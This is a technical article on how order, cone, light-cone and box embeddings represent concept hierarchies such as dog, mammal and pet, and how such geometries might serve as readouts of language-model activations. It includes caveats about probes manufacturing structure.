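# Box, cone and hyperbolic embeddings as tools for reading the concept hierarchies inside language models

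## Concept hierarchies, partial orders and model activations

A concept hierarchy arranges categories from specific to general. For example, a dog is a mammal, and a mammal is an animal. People usually draw a hierarchy as a diagram of nodes and links, but researchers in knowledge representation also represent it geometrically. Each concept becomes a point or region in a space of many dimensions, and the positions of the two concepts represent a relation such as "a dog is a mammal". The usual choices are cones, boxes and points in hyperbolic space, a curved space with more room for branching trees than flat space has.

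These shapes can also be used to study language models. A model computes with vectors, which are lists of thousands of numbers, and nobody writes a taxonomy into them. If the vectors still encode a hierarchy, a cone, box or hyperbolic map might make it readable, including ethically important parts such as which concepts fall under person, pet, pest or harm.

### Seven concepts and their order

We can order the seven concepts animal, mammal, fish, pet, dog, wolf and goldfish by writing a ≤ b when every a is a b. This relation is reflexive (every dog is a dog), transitive (if every dog is a mammal and every mammal is an animal, then every dog is an animal) and antisymmetric (if every a is a b and every b is an a, then a and b are the same concept). A relation with these three properties is a partial order. "Partial" means that some pairs may not be ordered, such as dog and wolf here.

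| Concept | Direct parents | All more general concepts |
|---|---|---|
| animal | none | none |
| mammal | animal | animal |
| fish | animal | animal |
| pet | animal | animal |
| dog | mammal, pet | mammal, pet, animal |
| wolf | mammal | mammal, animal |
| goldfish | fish, pet | fish, pet, animal |

The middle column holds eight direct links. Following them upward as far as they go produces the right-hand column, the transitive closure, with eleven. Seven concepts make 21 pairs, so ten pairs remain unrelated. (Putting dog under pet is a simplification. A stray is a dog and nobody's pet.)

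Without pet, the diagram is a tree, in which each concept has at most one direct parent. Adding pet gives dog and goldfish a second parent each and turns the tree into a directed acyclic graph (DAG), in which links run one way and no chain of links leads back to its start.

The join of two concepts is the most specific concept above both. For dog and wolf it is mammal, for dog and goldfish it is pet, and for wolf and goldfish it is animal. The meet is the most general concept below both, so the meet of mammal and pet is dog. Two concepts may have no join or no meet. If cat is added under both mammal and pet, then dog and cat have no join, because mammal and pet are both candidates and neither is below the other. Mammal and pet no longer have a meet either, because dog and cat are both candidates for it.

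Mammal and fish are disjoint, meaning that nothing is both, but this cannot be inferred from the order. No listed concept falls under both mammal and fish. The same is true of wolf and pet, yet someone could keep a wolf as a pet. Disjointness must therefore be stated separately, and a geometry that reproduces all eleven inclusions may still let mammal and fish overlap.

The order also does not determine which concepts are near each other. Dog and goldfish are two links apart through pet, the same distance as dog and wolf through mammal. Deleting pet raises the distance from dog to goldfish to four links but leaves every inclusion among the other six concepts unchanged. Containment also shows which of dog and mammal is more general, which distance alone cannot do because it is symmetric.

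### WordNet as the yardstick

To test whether a shape or a model reproduces a hierarchy, researchers need an existing hierarchy to compare it with. For English nouns they usually choose WordNet, a lexical database that psychologists and linguists at Princeton began in 1985. WordNet groups words into synsets, sets of synonyms such as {board, plank} that each stand for one meaning. Miller, Beckwith and colleagues (1993), in *Introduction to WordNet*, test for an is-a link by whether native speakers accept a sentence of the form "An x is a (kind of) y". The more general term is the hypernym, and the more specific one is the hyponym, which inherits all the features of the terms above it. Miller (1995), in *WordNet*, reports that the database held more than 90,000 word senses. WordNet is a convenient outside standard because it is large, searchable by a program, and compiled without reference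 to any language model. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, use its hypernym graph as their working definition of semantic hierarchy.

WordNet's noun hierarchy is almost a tree. Miller and colleagues expect one direct hypernym per noun and call exceptions rare; their example is the piano, which is both a musical instrument and a piece of furniture. Dog is also an exception, with two hypernyms, canine and domestic animal, listed in the documentation of NLTK, a Python toolkit for working with language. The transitive closure printed there contains fourteen concepts more general than dog. Animal is two steps from dog through domestic animal and seven through canine, so the distance depends on the path. NLTK's *Sample usage for wordnet* also computes the join of dog and cat, their lowest common hypernym, which is carnivore.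 Goldfish has only one parent, cyprinid (the carp family), in the WordNet data behind ConceptNet's *en goldfish (n, animal)*. The seven-concept example therefore adds to WordNet by placing goldfish under pet, and for dog it uses "pet" in place of "domestic animal".

Experimenters often remove even the few cases in WordNet where a concept has more than one parent. Nava and Wyart cut the DAG down to a tree by choosing the parents that give the greatest depth, so dog keeps canine and loses domestic animal. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) uses only datasets in which every concept has a single parent. Good results on such data don't show whether a model's vectors place dog under both mammal and pet.

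WordNet is an imperfect yardstick. McCrae, Rudnicka and Bond launched an open successor because the Princeton version had hardly changed in years, contained many errors and drew some distinctions between senses too finely or too coarsely. The 2025 edition of that successor, Open English WordNet, has 107,519 synsets, according to PyPI's *a Python library for wordnets*. WordNet's hierarchy also reflects its compilers' judgments. For example, the 1993 design places person beside animal under living thing, rather than under animal.

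### Activations and unembedding vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is an activation. At the top of the stack the model scores every item in its vocabulary as the possible next token, using one stored vector per item, the unembedding vector. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes the probability of the next token y after a context x as

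$$\Pr(y \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\lambda(x)^{\top}\gamma(y)\right)$$

Here γ(y) is the unembedding vector of the token y, and λ(x) is the context embedding, which *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) defines as the last layer's output for the last token. A larger dot product of the two vectors makes the token y more probable.

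Unembedding vectors are easy to study because each vocabulary item has exactly one, whatever the text. However, a concept that takes several tokens, such as Babe Ruth, has no vector of its own, and the noun "pet" shares a vector with the verb "pet".

Activations are available for any concept at any layer, but they change with the context. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, placed about a thousand words in a neutral prompt and then in prompts that stressed aspects of the word, such as its category or the feelings it evokes. Across their models, the most important direction of movement explained only 7 to 15 percent of the variation in how the words shifted, because each word moved in its own way. "The" activation for *dog* therefore depends on which contexts were chosen, and is usually an average over them.

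The formula also gives the same predictions if every unembedding vector is multiplied by an invertible matrix A and every context embedding by the inverse transpose of A, because all the dot products stay the same. But angles and lengths can change a great deal, so how near dog is to wolf depends on a choice of how to measure distance, which the formula does not provide. Containment is preserved, because a region inside another stays inside when the same invertible linear map is applied to both.

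### Concepts as directions, and what a model's ontology could be

Most work on concepts inside language models starts from the linear representation hypothesis. In the version that Elhage and colleagues popularised in 2022, neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. If the concept "mammal" has a direction, the dot product of an activation with that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to an activation should push the output toward mammals.

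Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong form (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). The strong form has counterexamples, such as days of the week, which lie on a circle in some models. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because any feature that turns out not to be a direction can be excluded from the "some". *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also treats the hypothesis as a family of claims, which differ in which representations they count as the same, an issue that already arises with the matrix A above. Lee and colleagues propose that anyone claiming linearity specify the model, layer, feature and data.

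The choice of feature can decide the result. The survey describes a model that other researchers trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers scored between 62 and 75 percent when they labelled the stone on a square as black or white. They reached 99 percent when the labels were "mine" and "yours" relative to the player about to move, so the model did represent the board state, but with a different division from the one the experimenters first tried.

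A model's ontology could be understood, modestly, as the set of categories that its vectors separate, which may or may not match English words, together with the inclusions that hold among those categories. For example, dog is included in mammal if any activation in the dog region also falls in the mammal region. Inclusion in this sense requires regions, and a direction alone gives only a graded score. Adding a threshold turns that score into a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. Getting a model to write "a dog is a mammal" tests its output, which can be correct however its vectors are arranged.

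### Training an embedding and fitting a readout

Researchers first used cones, boxes and hyperbolic points to represent hierarchies that were already known. Lee and colleagues trace this work through order embeddings (2016), hyperbolic embeddings (2017) and box embeddings (2018), whose designers held that ordinary vectors represent such relations poorly. The position of every concept is a free parameter, and training moves the shapes until they agree with known links, such as dog ≤ mammal and goldfish ≤ pet. Success shows that the shapes can represent the hierarchy, and perhaps that they can predict links left out of training. It is not evidence about language models, because the procedure doesn't involve one. Retraining a language model's encoder until its outputs form a taxonomy belongs in the same category, because the training puts the taxonomy there.

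A readout keeps the language model frozen and fits only a map from its activations to cones, boxes or hyperbolic points. A good fit is meant to reveal something about the activations, but whether it does depends on how much of that fit the map could have produced by itself.

### How a readout can manufacture a hierarchy

A linear readout can supply the whole hierarchy itself. Suppose the readout is a matrix W, and the columns of a matrix X are the activations, one per concept. If those columns are linearly independent, then for any table of target positions T there is a W with WX = T exactly. Gemma 2B's vectors have 2,048 entries, so a linear map can place up to 2,048 linearly independent activations in any arrangement, whether that is the correct taxonomy or one where dog is a kind of goldfish. A perfect fit with seven concepts is therefore trivial to achieve. More elaborate readouts are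 even more flexible.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases of this kind and takes its name from a brain-imaging demonstration in which a standard analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. In the paper's own example, a simple probe (a classifier trained on activations) predicts the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences with some success, even though the BERT language model processing them has random weights. Random weights scramble the words of a sentence without erasing them, so a probe can detect "awful" in a network that has learned nothing. According to the paper, a deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations may fit the same activations equally well. If a cone readout and a hyperbolic readout both score highly on the same model, the scores do not establish that the model uses either geometry.

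Sakata and colleagues applied most of the standard safeguards. In four models and five domains, they fitted linear maps from the activation of a child concept (Tokyo) to that of its parent (Japan), and derived a direction for each parent. For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. Holding out whole branches is stricter than holding out single links, because a single held-out link may follow from the training data by transitivity, as dog ≤ animal follows from dog ≤ mammal and mammal ≤ animal.

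They then shuffled the parent labels of the test items among concepts at the same depth. Accuracy fell from between 0.74 and 0.84 to below 0.02, so the maps recover particular parents and not just the difference between a country and a continent. However, they shuffled the labels after fitting the maps, so this test doesn't show how much structure a readout could find in a false hierarchy. Measuring that requires scrambling the hierarchy before fitting, then checking how accurately the readout reproduces it.

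Random vectors and random networks provide other nulls, comparison cases in which there is nothing to find. They matter most for geometric claims, because in high dimensions even vectors for unrelated concepts are nearly perpendicular. A network with the same architecture and random weights shows how much of a result depends on training, but each null rules out only one explanation.

Editing activations tests whether the model uses the information the readout finds. Sakata and colleagues took the prompt "Paris is part of", subtracted the direction for France from the activation of "Paris", added the one for Germany, and checked whether Germany became the likelier continuation. In Llama 3.1 8B, such edits succeeded in 56 percent of cases, against 0.14 percent for random directions of equal length. In Qwen3 14B, the readout picked the right parent for organisms with an accuracy of 0.80, but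 the edits worked only 12 percent of the time, so the directions that recovered the parent had little effect on what the model predicted.

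## Cones in flat space: a concept as everything beyond a point

A readout maps activations into a geometry, and the simplest geometry for a hierarchy is flat space in which points are compared coordinate by coordinate. Each concept is a point, and one concept falls under another if its point is at least as large in every coordinate. The region for "mammal" is everything beyond the mammal point, a corner-shaped cone that extends away from the origin without end and contains the cone for "dog".

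### Order embeddings

Vendrov, Kiros and colleagues (2015), in *Order-Embeddings of Images and Language*, proposed this scheme. They require that a concept u fall under a concept v exactly when the point for u falls under the point for v. For vectors without negative entries, "falls under" means

$$x \le y \iff x_i \ge y_i \text{ for every coordinate } i$$

The inequality flips because larger numbers stand for more specific concepts. The origin is above everything, so in the running example it can stand for animal. Four coordinates are enough for all seven concepts: the first marks mammals, the second fish, the third pets, and the fourth sets wolf apart from other mammals.

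To measure how badly a pair breaks the order, Vendrov and colleagues use the penalty

$$E(x, y) = \lVert \max(0,\, y - x) \rVert^2$$

where the maximum applies to each coordinate separately. The penalty is zero exactly when x falls under y. For dog under mammal, y − x is (0,0,−1,0), which has no positive entry, so the cost is 0. For dog under fish it is (−1,1,−1,0), and the single positive entry costs 1.

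| Concept | Point | Cost of placing it under mammal | under fish | under pet | under dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | (0,0,0,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| mammal | (1,0,0,0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| fish | (0,1,0,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| pet | (0,0,1,0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| dog | (1,0,1,0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| wolf | (1,0,0,1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| goldfish | (0,1,1,0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The penalty is 0 for placing dog under mammal and 1 for placing mammal under dog, so unlike a distance, it depends on the order of the two concepts. A concept can also have two parents, as dog does with mammal and pet.

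Joins and meets are easy to compute. *Probabilistic Embedding of Knowledge Graphs with Box Lattice Measures* (Vilnis, Li and colleagues, 2018) points out that the join of two points takes the smaller number in each coordinate and the meet takes the larger. The join of dog and wolf is (1,0,0,0), which is mammal, and the join of dog and goldfish is pet. The meet of mammal and pet is dog. Mammal and fish also have a meet, (1,1,0,0), but no concept on the list occupies that point. None occupies (1,0,1,1) either, where a pet wolf would be. The geometry doesn't distinguish the first combination, which is impossible, from the second, which is merely rare.

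Training on true pairs alone would fail, because putting every concept at the same point makes every penalty zero. Vendrov and colleagues therefore take each true pair (u, v), replace one of its members with a random concept to get a false pair (u′, v′), and minimise

$$\sum E(f(u), f(v)) + \max\{0,\ \alpha - E(f(u'), f(v'))\}$$

so that false pairs must cost at least the margin α. Their WordNet experiment sets α to 1. The seven points above already satisfy that, since every wrong placement among them costs at least 1. So do many other arrangements. Moving dog to (9,0,30,0) breaks no inclusion and creates no false one, yet its distance from mammal grows from 1 to about 31. Vilnis and colleagues count this slack as an advantage, because it leaves room to fit complicated structure. It also means that an order embedding says very little about which concepts are near each other.

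Vendrov and colleagues tested a 50-coordinate embedding on 82,192 WordNet concepts, withholding 4,000 of the 838,073 pairs in the transitive closure for testing. The embedding told true pairs from randomly corrupted ones with 90.6 percent accuracy. The same model with a symmetric cosine distance reached 84.2 percent, which is good evidence that direction matters. But a rule that involves no learning, and accepts only pairs that follow by transitivity from the remaining ones, reached 88.2 percent, so the embedding's gain over it is small. Random corruption also seldom produces plausible false pairs, such as dog under wolf.

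A second experiment in the same paper comes closer to a readout. It treats a caption as more general than the image it describes. Vendrov and colleagues froze an image-recognition network and trained a caption encoder together with a matrix that maps the network's activations, 4,096 numbers per image, to 1,024 coordinates. The top-ranked caption for an image was correct 46.7 percent of the time, compared with 45.4 percent using cosine distance and 11.2 percent with the order reversed. However, they also scaled every vector to length one, and when two different vectors have the same length, each is smaller than the other in at least one coordinate. No caption's cone could therefore contain an image with a different vector. Captions were ranked only by how small their violations were, so a readout trained with a containment penalty can evidently score well with hardly any containment.

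### Why mammal and fish must overlap

An order embedding gives a yes or no answer, and some uses call for degrees. Lai and Hockenmaier (2017), in *Learning to Predict Denotational Probabilities For Modeling Entailment*, wanted the probability that a phrase describes a randomly drawn photograph, estimated from 30,000 captioned images. They kept the cones and gave each one a finite size:

$$p(x) = \exp\Big(-\sum_i x_i\Big)$$

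The origin has probability 1, and points further out have lower probabilities. The cones of two phrases overlap in another cone, which starts at their meet, the point that takes the larger of their two numbers in each coordinate. The size of this overlap is the probability that both phrases apply. In the example, mammal has probability e⁻¹, about 0.37, and dog has e⁻², about 0.14. The probability of mammal given dog is 1, as it should be, and the probability of dog given mammal is about 0.37.

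Mammal and fish cause trouble. Their meet is (1,1,0,0), so the probability of being both is e⁻², about 0.14, when it ought to be 0. No better choice of coordinates would remove the overlap. For any two nonnegative numbers, max(a, b) ≤ a + b, because the sum contains the larger number and adds something that is at least zero. Applying this in every coordinate gives

$$p(x, y) = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \max(x_i, y_i)\Big) \ \ge\ \exp\Big(-\sum_i x_i - \sum_i y_i\Big) = p(x)\,p(y)$$

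Two concepts can therefore never be negatively correlated. Their joint probability is lowest when they are independent, which requires at least one of the two to be zero in each coordinate. Mammal and fish already meet that condition. Learning that something is a dog leaves the probability that it is a fish unchanged at 0.37.

Vilnis and colleagues proved that changing how a cone's size is measured cannot fix this problem if the measure is built up axis by axis. Rescaling each axis can make any such measure uniform between 0 and 1, and every cone then becomes a box that runs from some lower value up to 1 on every axis. All these boxes share the corner (1, …, 1), so they always overlap, and by too much. They left open whether a measure that makes the axes depend on one another could avoid the problem. Their solution was to let the upper ends vary too, which turns the cones into ordinary boxes.

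Lai and Hockenmaier were aware of the limitation, but their model still performed well. On 4.6 million test pairs, each with at least one phrase absent from training, predicted and actual conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.949. This is probably because most phrases in captions are rare. The model requires p(x | y) to be at least p(x), which is harmless when p(x) is 0.001 but a serious problem for broad categories. An auditor who used these cones to check whether a model keeps broad categories such as person and pest apart would find an overlap whatever the activations contained.

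### Cones that open in different directions

Strictly, a convex cone is a set of vectors closed under addition and under multiplication by nonnegative numbers. It is polyhedral if it has finitely many flat sides. The region beyond a point in an order embedding is a polyhedral cone shifted away from the origin. This region is also an intersection of half-spaces, one for each coordinate, so attribute directions taken from a language model could in principle supply its sides. Any other convex cone K that contains no complete line also defines an order, in which x falls under y when x − y lies in K. Changing the shape doesn't help represent disjoint concepts, because if K has any interior, two shifted copies of it always meet somewhere far out.

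Özçep, Leemhuis and Wolter (2020), in *Cone Semantics for Logics with Negation*, instead keep every apex at the origin and let the cones open in different directions. Their cones are axis-aligned: on each axis a concept takes the whole line, the nonnegative half, the nonpositive half or only zero. That makes 4ⁿ possible cones in n dimensions. Here is a version of the animals with two axes, where ℝ₊ is the nonnegative half of an axis and ℝ₋ the nonpositive half:

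- mammal is ℝ₊ × ℝ₊, the upper right quadrant
- dog is ℝ₊ × {0} and wolf is {0} × ℝ₊, the two edges of that quadrant
- fish is ℝ₋ × ℝ₋, the lower left quadrant

Mammal and fish now share only the origin, and the scheme allows no individuals there, so the two concepts are disjoint. Dog and wolf are also disjoint, and both still lie inside mammal.

Negation needs some care. The ordinary complement of the mammal quadrant is the other three quadrants, which together are not convex. Özçep and colleagues use the polar cone, which contains every vector whose dot product with each member of the original cone is zero or negative:

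$$X^{\circ} = \{v : \langle v, w \rangle \le 0 \text{ for all } w \in X\}$$

The polar of the mammal quadrant is the opposite quadrant, so in this small example "not a mammal" and "fish" are the same region. If the dot product measures similarity, the polar contains every point that has no positive similarity to any mammal. Taking the polar twice returns the original cone, as a double negation should. "Or" is the polar of the overlap of the two concepts' polars, which makes "dog or wolf" the whole mammal quadrant.

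The point (1,1) lies in that quadrant but on neither edge. It is also outside the polar of dog, ℝ₋ × ℝ. The model therefore contains an individual that is a mammal, and a dog or a wolf, without specifying which. Özçep and colleagues want such gaps because an ontology usually leaves some facts undetermined, and a faithful model should do the same. In a readout, this gap would be a third possible result for an activation, besides "in dog" and "in not-dog".

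Their main theorem concerns ALC, a logic for ontologies that has "and", "or", "not" and quantifiers over relations. An ALC ontology is consistent in the ordinary sense exactly when it has a model made of these cones, with a limit on how deeply the quantifiers nest. The construction can need many dimensions, because it uses one axis for every two atoms. Atoms are the finest combinations that the concepts allow, such as "pet, mammal and not a dog". Ten logically unrelated concepts have 1,024 atoms and so need 512 axes. The paper sketches a way to learn such cones from data but reports no experiment. *Knowledge Base Embeddings* (Bourgaux, Guimarães and colleagues, 2024) surveys related methods and finds that many of them, especially the implemented ones, lack theoretical properties that the literature attributes to them, or cannot have those properties together.

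The concept regions of a language model need not line up with a common set of axes, and without that alignment the logic changes. Leemhuis, Özçep and Wolter (2020), in *Orthologics for Cones*, studied convex cones in arbitrary positions. In this setting, "or" covers both cones and everything between them. Suppose dog and wolf are narrow cones with a gap between them, and goldfish is a third narrow cone in the gap. Goldfish then lies entirely inside "dog or wolf", even though it overlaps neither cone.

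"Not" can also mean either that two cones are disjoint or that one lies in the other's polar. Two narrow cones 30 degrees apart are disjoint because they share only the origin, but neither lies in the other's polar, which contains only directions at least 90 degrees from every direction in the cone. Polars are also a problem for a readout because they depend on angles, which an invertible change of coordinates can alter without affecting the model's predictions. After such a change, a cone that counted as "not mammal" may no longer do so.

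Research on steering models uses "concept cone" differently, to mean all nonnegative combinations of a set of directions. Such a cone encodes no order between concepts. For example, *From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025) uses several directions for truth, while *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) uses all the directions of a feature dictionary.

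### Light cones

Physics supplies another cone that defines a partial order. In Minkowski spacetime, the flat spacetime of special relativity, a point is an event with a time and a place. An event Y can influence a later event X if light leaving Y has time to reach X:

$$t_X - t_Y \ \ge\ \lVert \vec{X} - \vec{Y} \rVert$$

An event's future light cone contains the events it can influence. If general concepts come earlier than specific ones, dog belongs in the future cone of mammal. *Directed Graph Embeddings in Pseudo-Riemannian Manifolds* (2021) traces the use of this spacetime for graphs back to 2015.

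The order can also be pictured as containment between disks. *Hyperbolic Disk Embeddings for Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Suzuki, Takahama and Onoda, 2019) represents each concept as a disk. One disk contains another when the distance between their centres is at most the difference of their radii. This is the light-cone condition, with the radius shrinking as time passes. With suitable notions of distance, the same framework covers order embeddings and hyperbolic entailment cones, their curved-space relatives. *Modeling Heterogeneous Hierarchies with Relation-specific Hyperbolic Cones* (Bai, Ren and colleagues, 2021) applies hyperbolic entailment cones to knowledge graphs.

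*The Geometry of Meaning* (Anabalón, Garcés and colleagues, 2025) places 82,115 WordNet nouns in a spacetime of only three dimensions, two of space and one of time. Each noun gets a random, fixed position in space and starts at time zero. The procedure then goes through the known pairs of general and specific nouns. If the specific noun is outside the general noun's future light cone, the procedure moves the specific noun to a later time, just far enough to bring it inside. It repeats this until no violations remain.

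This procedure uses no negative pairs, so nothing keeps unrelated nouns out of each other's cones. The places all lie in a square two units wide, so any event at least about 2.8 time units later than another is in its cone, wherever the two are. Being in the cone is therefore not enough to make one noun a kind of another. Anabalón and colleagues add the rule that a noun's parent is the event in its past cone with the smallest spacetime interval, which is the squared time difference minus the squared distance. Retrieval thus depends heavily on the interval, although they describe it as a matter of causality and not distance.

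The first pass, run in batches of 10,000 nouns, recovered the full chain of ancestors without error for about 90 percent of the nouns. A repair step moved the others close to their correct parents and repeated until all 82,115 chains were right, which took about eight hours on a desktop processor. Each noun had only one chain because the researchers had picked one wherever WordNet offered several. They handled multiple parents separately, in the subtree of 1,182 mammal terms, by moving a noun's two parents to within a millionth of a unit of each other and having the program read such close pairs as joint parents. The program also recovered that subtree perfectly. Because the repair step uses the correct answers and the researchers withheld no pairs, the 100 percent score shows that the geometry can store these chains but is no evidence that it would place a new noun correctly.

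Mathematicians have proved that the causal order alone cannot represent all discrete data, contrary to Anabalón and colleagues' suggestion that "all discrete data has a perfect geometrical representation that is three-dimensional". According to *Ordering Events in Minkowski Space*, light cones can reproduce a finite partial order if and only if nested spheres can, and some finite partial orders cannot be represented by spheres in any dimension. *The Boolean lattice $\mathcal{B}_6$ is not a sphere order* (2026) gives a small example. It has one concept for each of the 64 combinations of six independent yes-or-no attributes, and a concept falls under another if it has all the other's attributes. No arrangement of light cones reproduces this order, although light cones can reproduce the version with five attributes. An order embedding can represent all 64 concepts in six coordinates, one per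 attribute.

Using more than one time dimension removes the obstacle. *Neural Spacetimes for DAG Representation Learning* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, Kratsios and colleagues, 2024) compares events only by their time coordinates. One event precedes another when it is earlier in all of them, much as in an order embedding. Separate space coordinates represent distance, so containment and distance are not tied together as they are in a single light cone. The paper proves that any finite DAG fits into such a space with its order exactly preserved and its distances distorted by a factor that grows at most logarithmically with the number of concepts. The space still cannot represent disjoint concepts, because any two events share some later event, however many time dimensions there are.

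## Boxes: a concept as a range on every axis

Vilnis and colleagues gave each concept an upper limit as well as a lower one so that concepts could be disjoint. A concept a has a lower corner a⁻ and an upper corner a⁺, and its region is the box of points between the two on every axis. One concept falls under another when its box lies inside the other's. Two concepts are disjoint if there is at least one axis on which their ranges don't overlap.

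### Volume as probability

If all the boxes lie in a unit square (or a unit cube with more axes), the volume of a box can serve as the probability of its concept. The overlap of two boxes is also a box. On each axis it runs from the larger of the two lower limits to the smaller of the two upper ones, so

$$P(a) = \prod_i (a_i^+ - a_i^-), \qquad P(a,b) = \prod_i \max\big(0,\ \min(a_i^+, b_i^+) - \max(a_i^-, b_i^-)\big)$$

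and P(a | b) is the overlap divided by the volume of b. Here are the seven animal concepts in two dimensions:

| Concept | Range on x | Range on y | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | 1 |
| mammal | [0, 0.6] | [0, 1] | 0.6 |
| fish | [0.7, 1] | [0, 1] | 0.3 |
| pet | [0, 1] | [0, 0.4] | 0.4 |
| dog | [0.1, 0.3] | [0.1, 0.3] | 0.04 |
| wolf | [0.4, 0.5] | [0.6, 0.8] | 0.02 |
| goldfish | [0.8, 0.9] | [0.1, 0.3] | 0.02 |

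The dog box lies inside the mammal box, so P(mammal | dog) is 1, while P(dog | mammal) is 0.04/0.6, or about 0.07. Mammal and pet share an area of 0.24, so P(pet | mammal) is 0.4. That is also the probability of pet overall, so the two concepts are independent. The mammal and fish boxes don't overlap on x, so their joint probability is 0. Cones of the same sizes would give them a joint probability of at least 0.18.

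As with cones, the inclusions do not fix the distances between concepts. The centre of dog is slightly closer to the centre of wolf than to that of goldfish, but moving goldfish to [0.7, 0.8] on x reverses this without changing any inclusion.

Vilnis and colleagues prove that two boxes can have any correlation from −1 to 1. Matching every probability for many concepts at once is a packing problem that often has no solution. They tried the method on 19 invented concepts in two dimensions, training only on the probabilities of single concepts and pairs. In the trained model, the probability of "grizzly bear" given "omnivore" was 0.29. Adding "brown" as a second condition raised it to 0.38, and adding "white" instead lowered it to 0, a drop that cones could not have produced.

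On the WordNet test where order embeddings scored 90.6 percent, boxes scored 92.2. Vilnis and colleagues set each concept's target volume to its number of descendants in WordNet divided by the total number of concepts, so a large box means that a concept has many dictionary entries below it, not that it has many instances in the world. They also stopped the randomly generated false pairs from changing the size of any box, because these pairs would otherwise shrink the boxes and make concepts artificially disjoint. If a readout trained on random false pairs separates the boxes for person and pest, the training procedure may be the cause.

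### "Or" and "not"

The join of two boxes is the smallest box that encloses both. For mammal and fish, this is the whole square, which is the box for animal, their join in the taxonomy. For dog and goldfish, it is [0.1, 0.9] × [0.1, 0.3], which lies inside pet but is much smaller. The join in the taxonomy is the smallest named concept whose box contains the enclosing box.

The box enclosing two concepts also contains whatever lies between them, such as a lizard at x = 0.65, as happens with "or" for cones in arbitrary positions. Boxes therefore break the distributive law, under which "x and (y or z)" equals "(x and y) or (x and z)". For example, if x = [0.3, 0.5], y = [0, 0.2] and z = [0.6, 1], the box for "y or z" is [0, 1], so the left side is [0.3, 0.5], but the right side is empty because x overlaps neither y nor z. Vilnis and colleagues correctly state that the law fails, but their one-dimensional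 example, x = [0, 0.3], y = [0.2, 0.6] and z = [0.5, 1], contains an arithmetic slip, and both sides equal [0.2, 0.3]. Order embeddings satisfy the law, and Vilnis and colleagues see its failure for boxes as closely tied to the ability to keep concepts disjoint.

The negation of a concept isn't a box either, since removing a box from the square leaves a region of some other shape. But its probability is still easy to compute by subtraction. For example, "a pet and not a mammal" has probability 0.4 − 0.24 = 0.16.

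### Why training stalls

Training adjusts each corner according to how a small move of that corner changes the loss. Suppose dog starts in the wrong place, at [0.8, 0.9] on x. Its overlap with mammal on that axis is max(0, 0.6 − 0.8) = 0. If dog moves 0.01 toward mammal, the overlap is still max(0, 0.6 − 0.79) = 0. The loss doesn't change, so the gradient is zero and dog stays where it is.

Vilnis and colleagues handled this case with a substitute for the overlap:

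$$P(a) + P(b) - P(a \vee b)$$

Here a ∨ b is the box enclosing a and b. It is at least as large as their union, so the expression never exceeds the true overlap. For mammal and the misplaced dog, whose volume is now 0.02, the expression equals 0.62 − 0.90 = −0.28. Moving dog 0.01 toward mammal raises it to −0.27, so training now has a slope to follow. Training shrinks the enclosing box and enlarges the two boxes inside it until they meet.

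In 2019, Li, Vilnis and colleagues called this substitute fragile and blurred the edges of the boxes instead (*Smoothing the Geometry of Probabilistic Box Embeddings*). A blurred box has a small density everywhere, so two distant boxes overlap slightly and training can still pull them together. The method improved results most on sparse data, where most boxes should be nearly disjoint.

Training can also get stuck when boxes overlap. Dasgupta, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Local Identifiability in Probabilistic Box Embeddings*, point out that if dog lies inside fish, a small shift of dog leaves the overlap unchanged. The same happens when two boxes form a cross. In one demonstration, the goal of training was to reduce the overlap of two crossed boxes. The blurred boxes of Li and colleagues became thinner but stayed crossed, while the boxes that Dasgupta and colleagues proposed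 moved apart.

In these Gumbel boxes, each limit is a random variable with a Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use for extreme values. The larger of two such variables with the same scale β is again a Gumbel variable, so the overlap of two Gumbel boxes is a Gumbel box too. On each axis, the limits of the overlap are centred at

$$\ell = \beta \log\left(e^{a^-/\beta} + e^{b^-/\beta}\right), \qquad u = -\beta \log\left(e^{-a^+/\beta} + e^{-b^+/\beta}\right)$$

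These are smooth versions of "the larger lower limit" and "the smaller upper limit", and both boxes influence each of them. The expected length of the overlap involves a Bessel function, which Dasgupta and colleagues replace with a softplus, a smooth version of max(0, t):

$$m(t) \approx \beta \log\left(1 + e^{t/\beta - 2\gamma}\right), \qquad t = u - \ell$$

where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. Multiplying the lengths over all axes gives the volume. With β = 0.1, the misplaced dog overlaps mammal on x by about 0.0040, and a move of 0.01 toward mammal raises this to 0.0044. That is enough of a slope for training to work with.

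A drawback of Gumbel boxes is that they blur containment. *Probabilistic Box Embeddings for Uncertain Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2021) acknowledges that, strictly speaking, statements such as "the dog box lies inside the mammal box" are not well defined for these boxes. If the limits in the table above are the centres of Gumbel variables with β = 0.1, P(mammal | dog) drops from 1 to about 0.66, and P(fish | mammal) rises from 0 to about 0.02. With β = 0.01, both are almost the same as before. Any claim that a readout found one concept inside another must therefore include the value of β.

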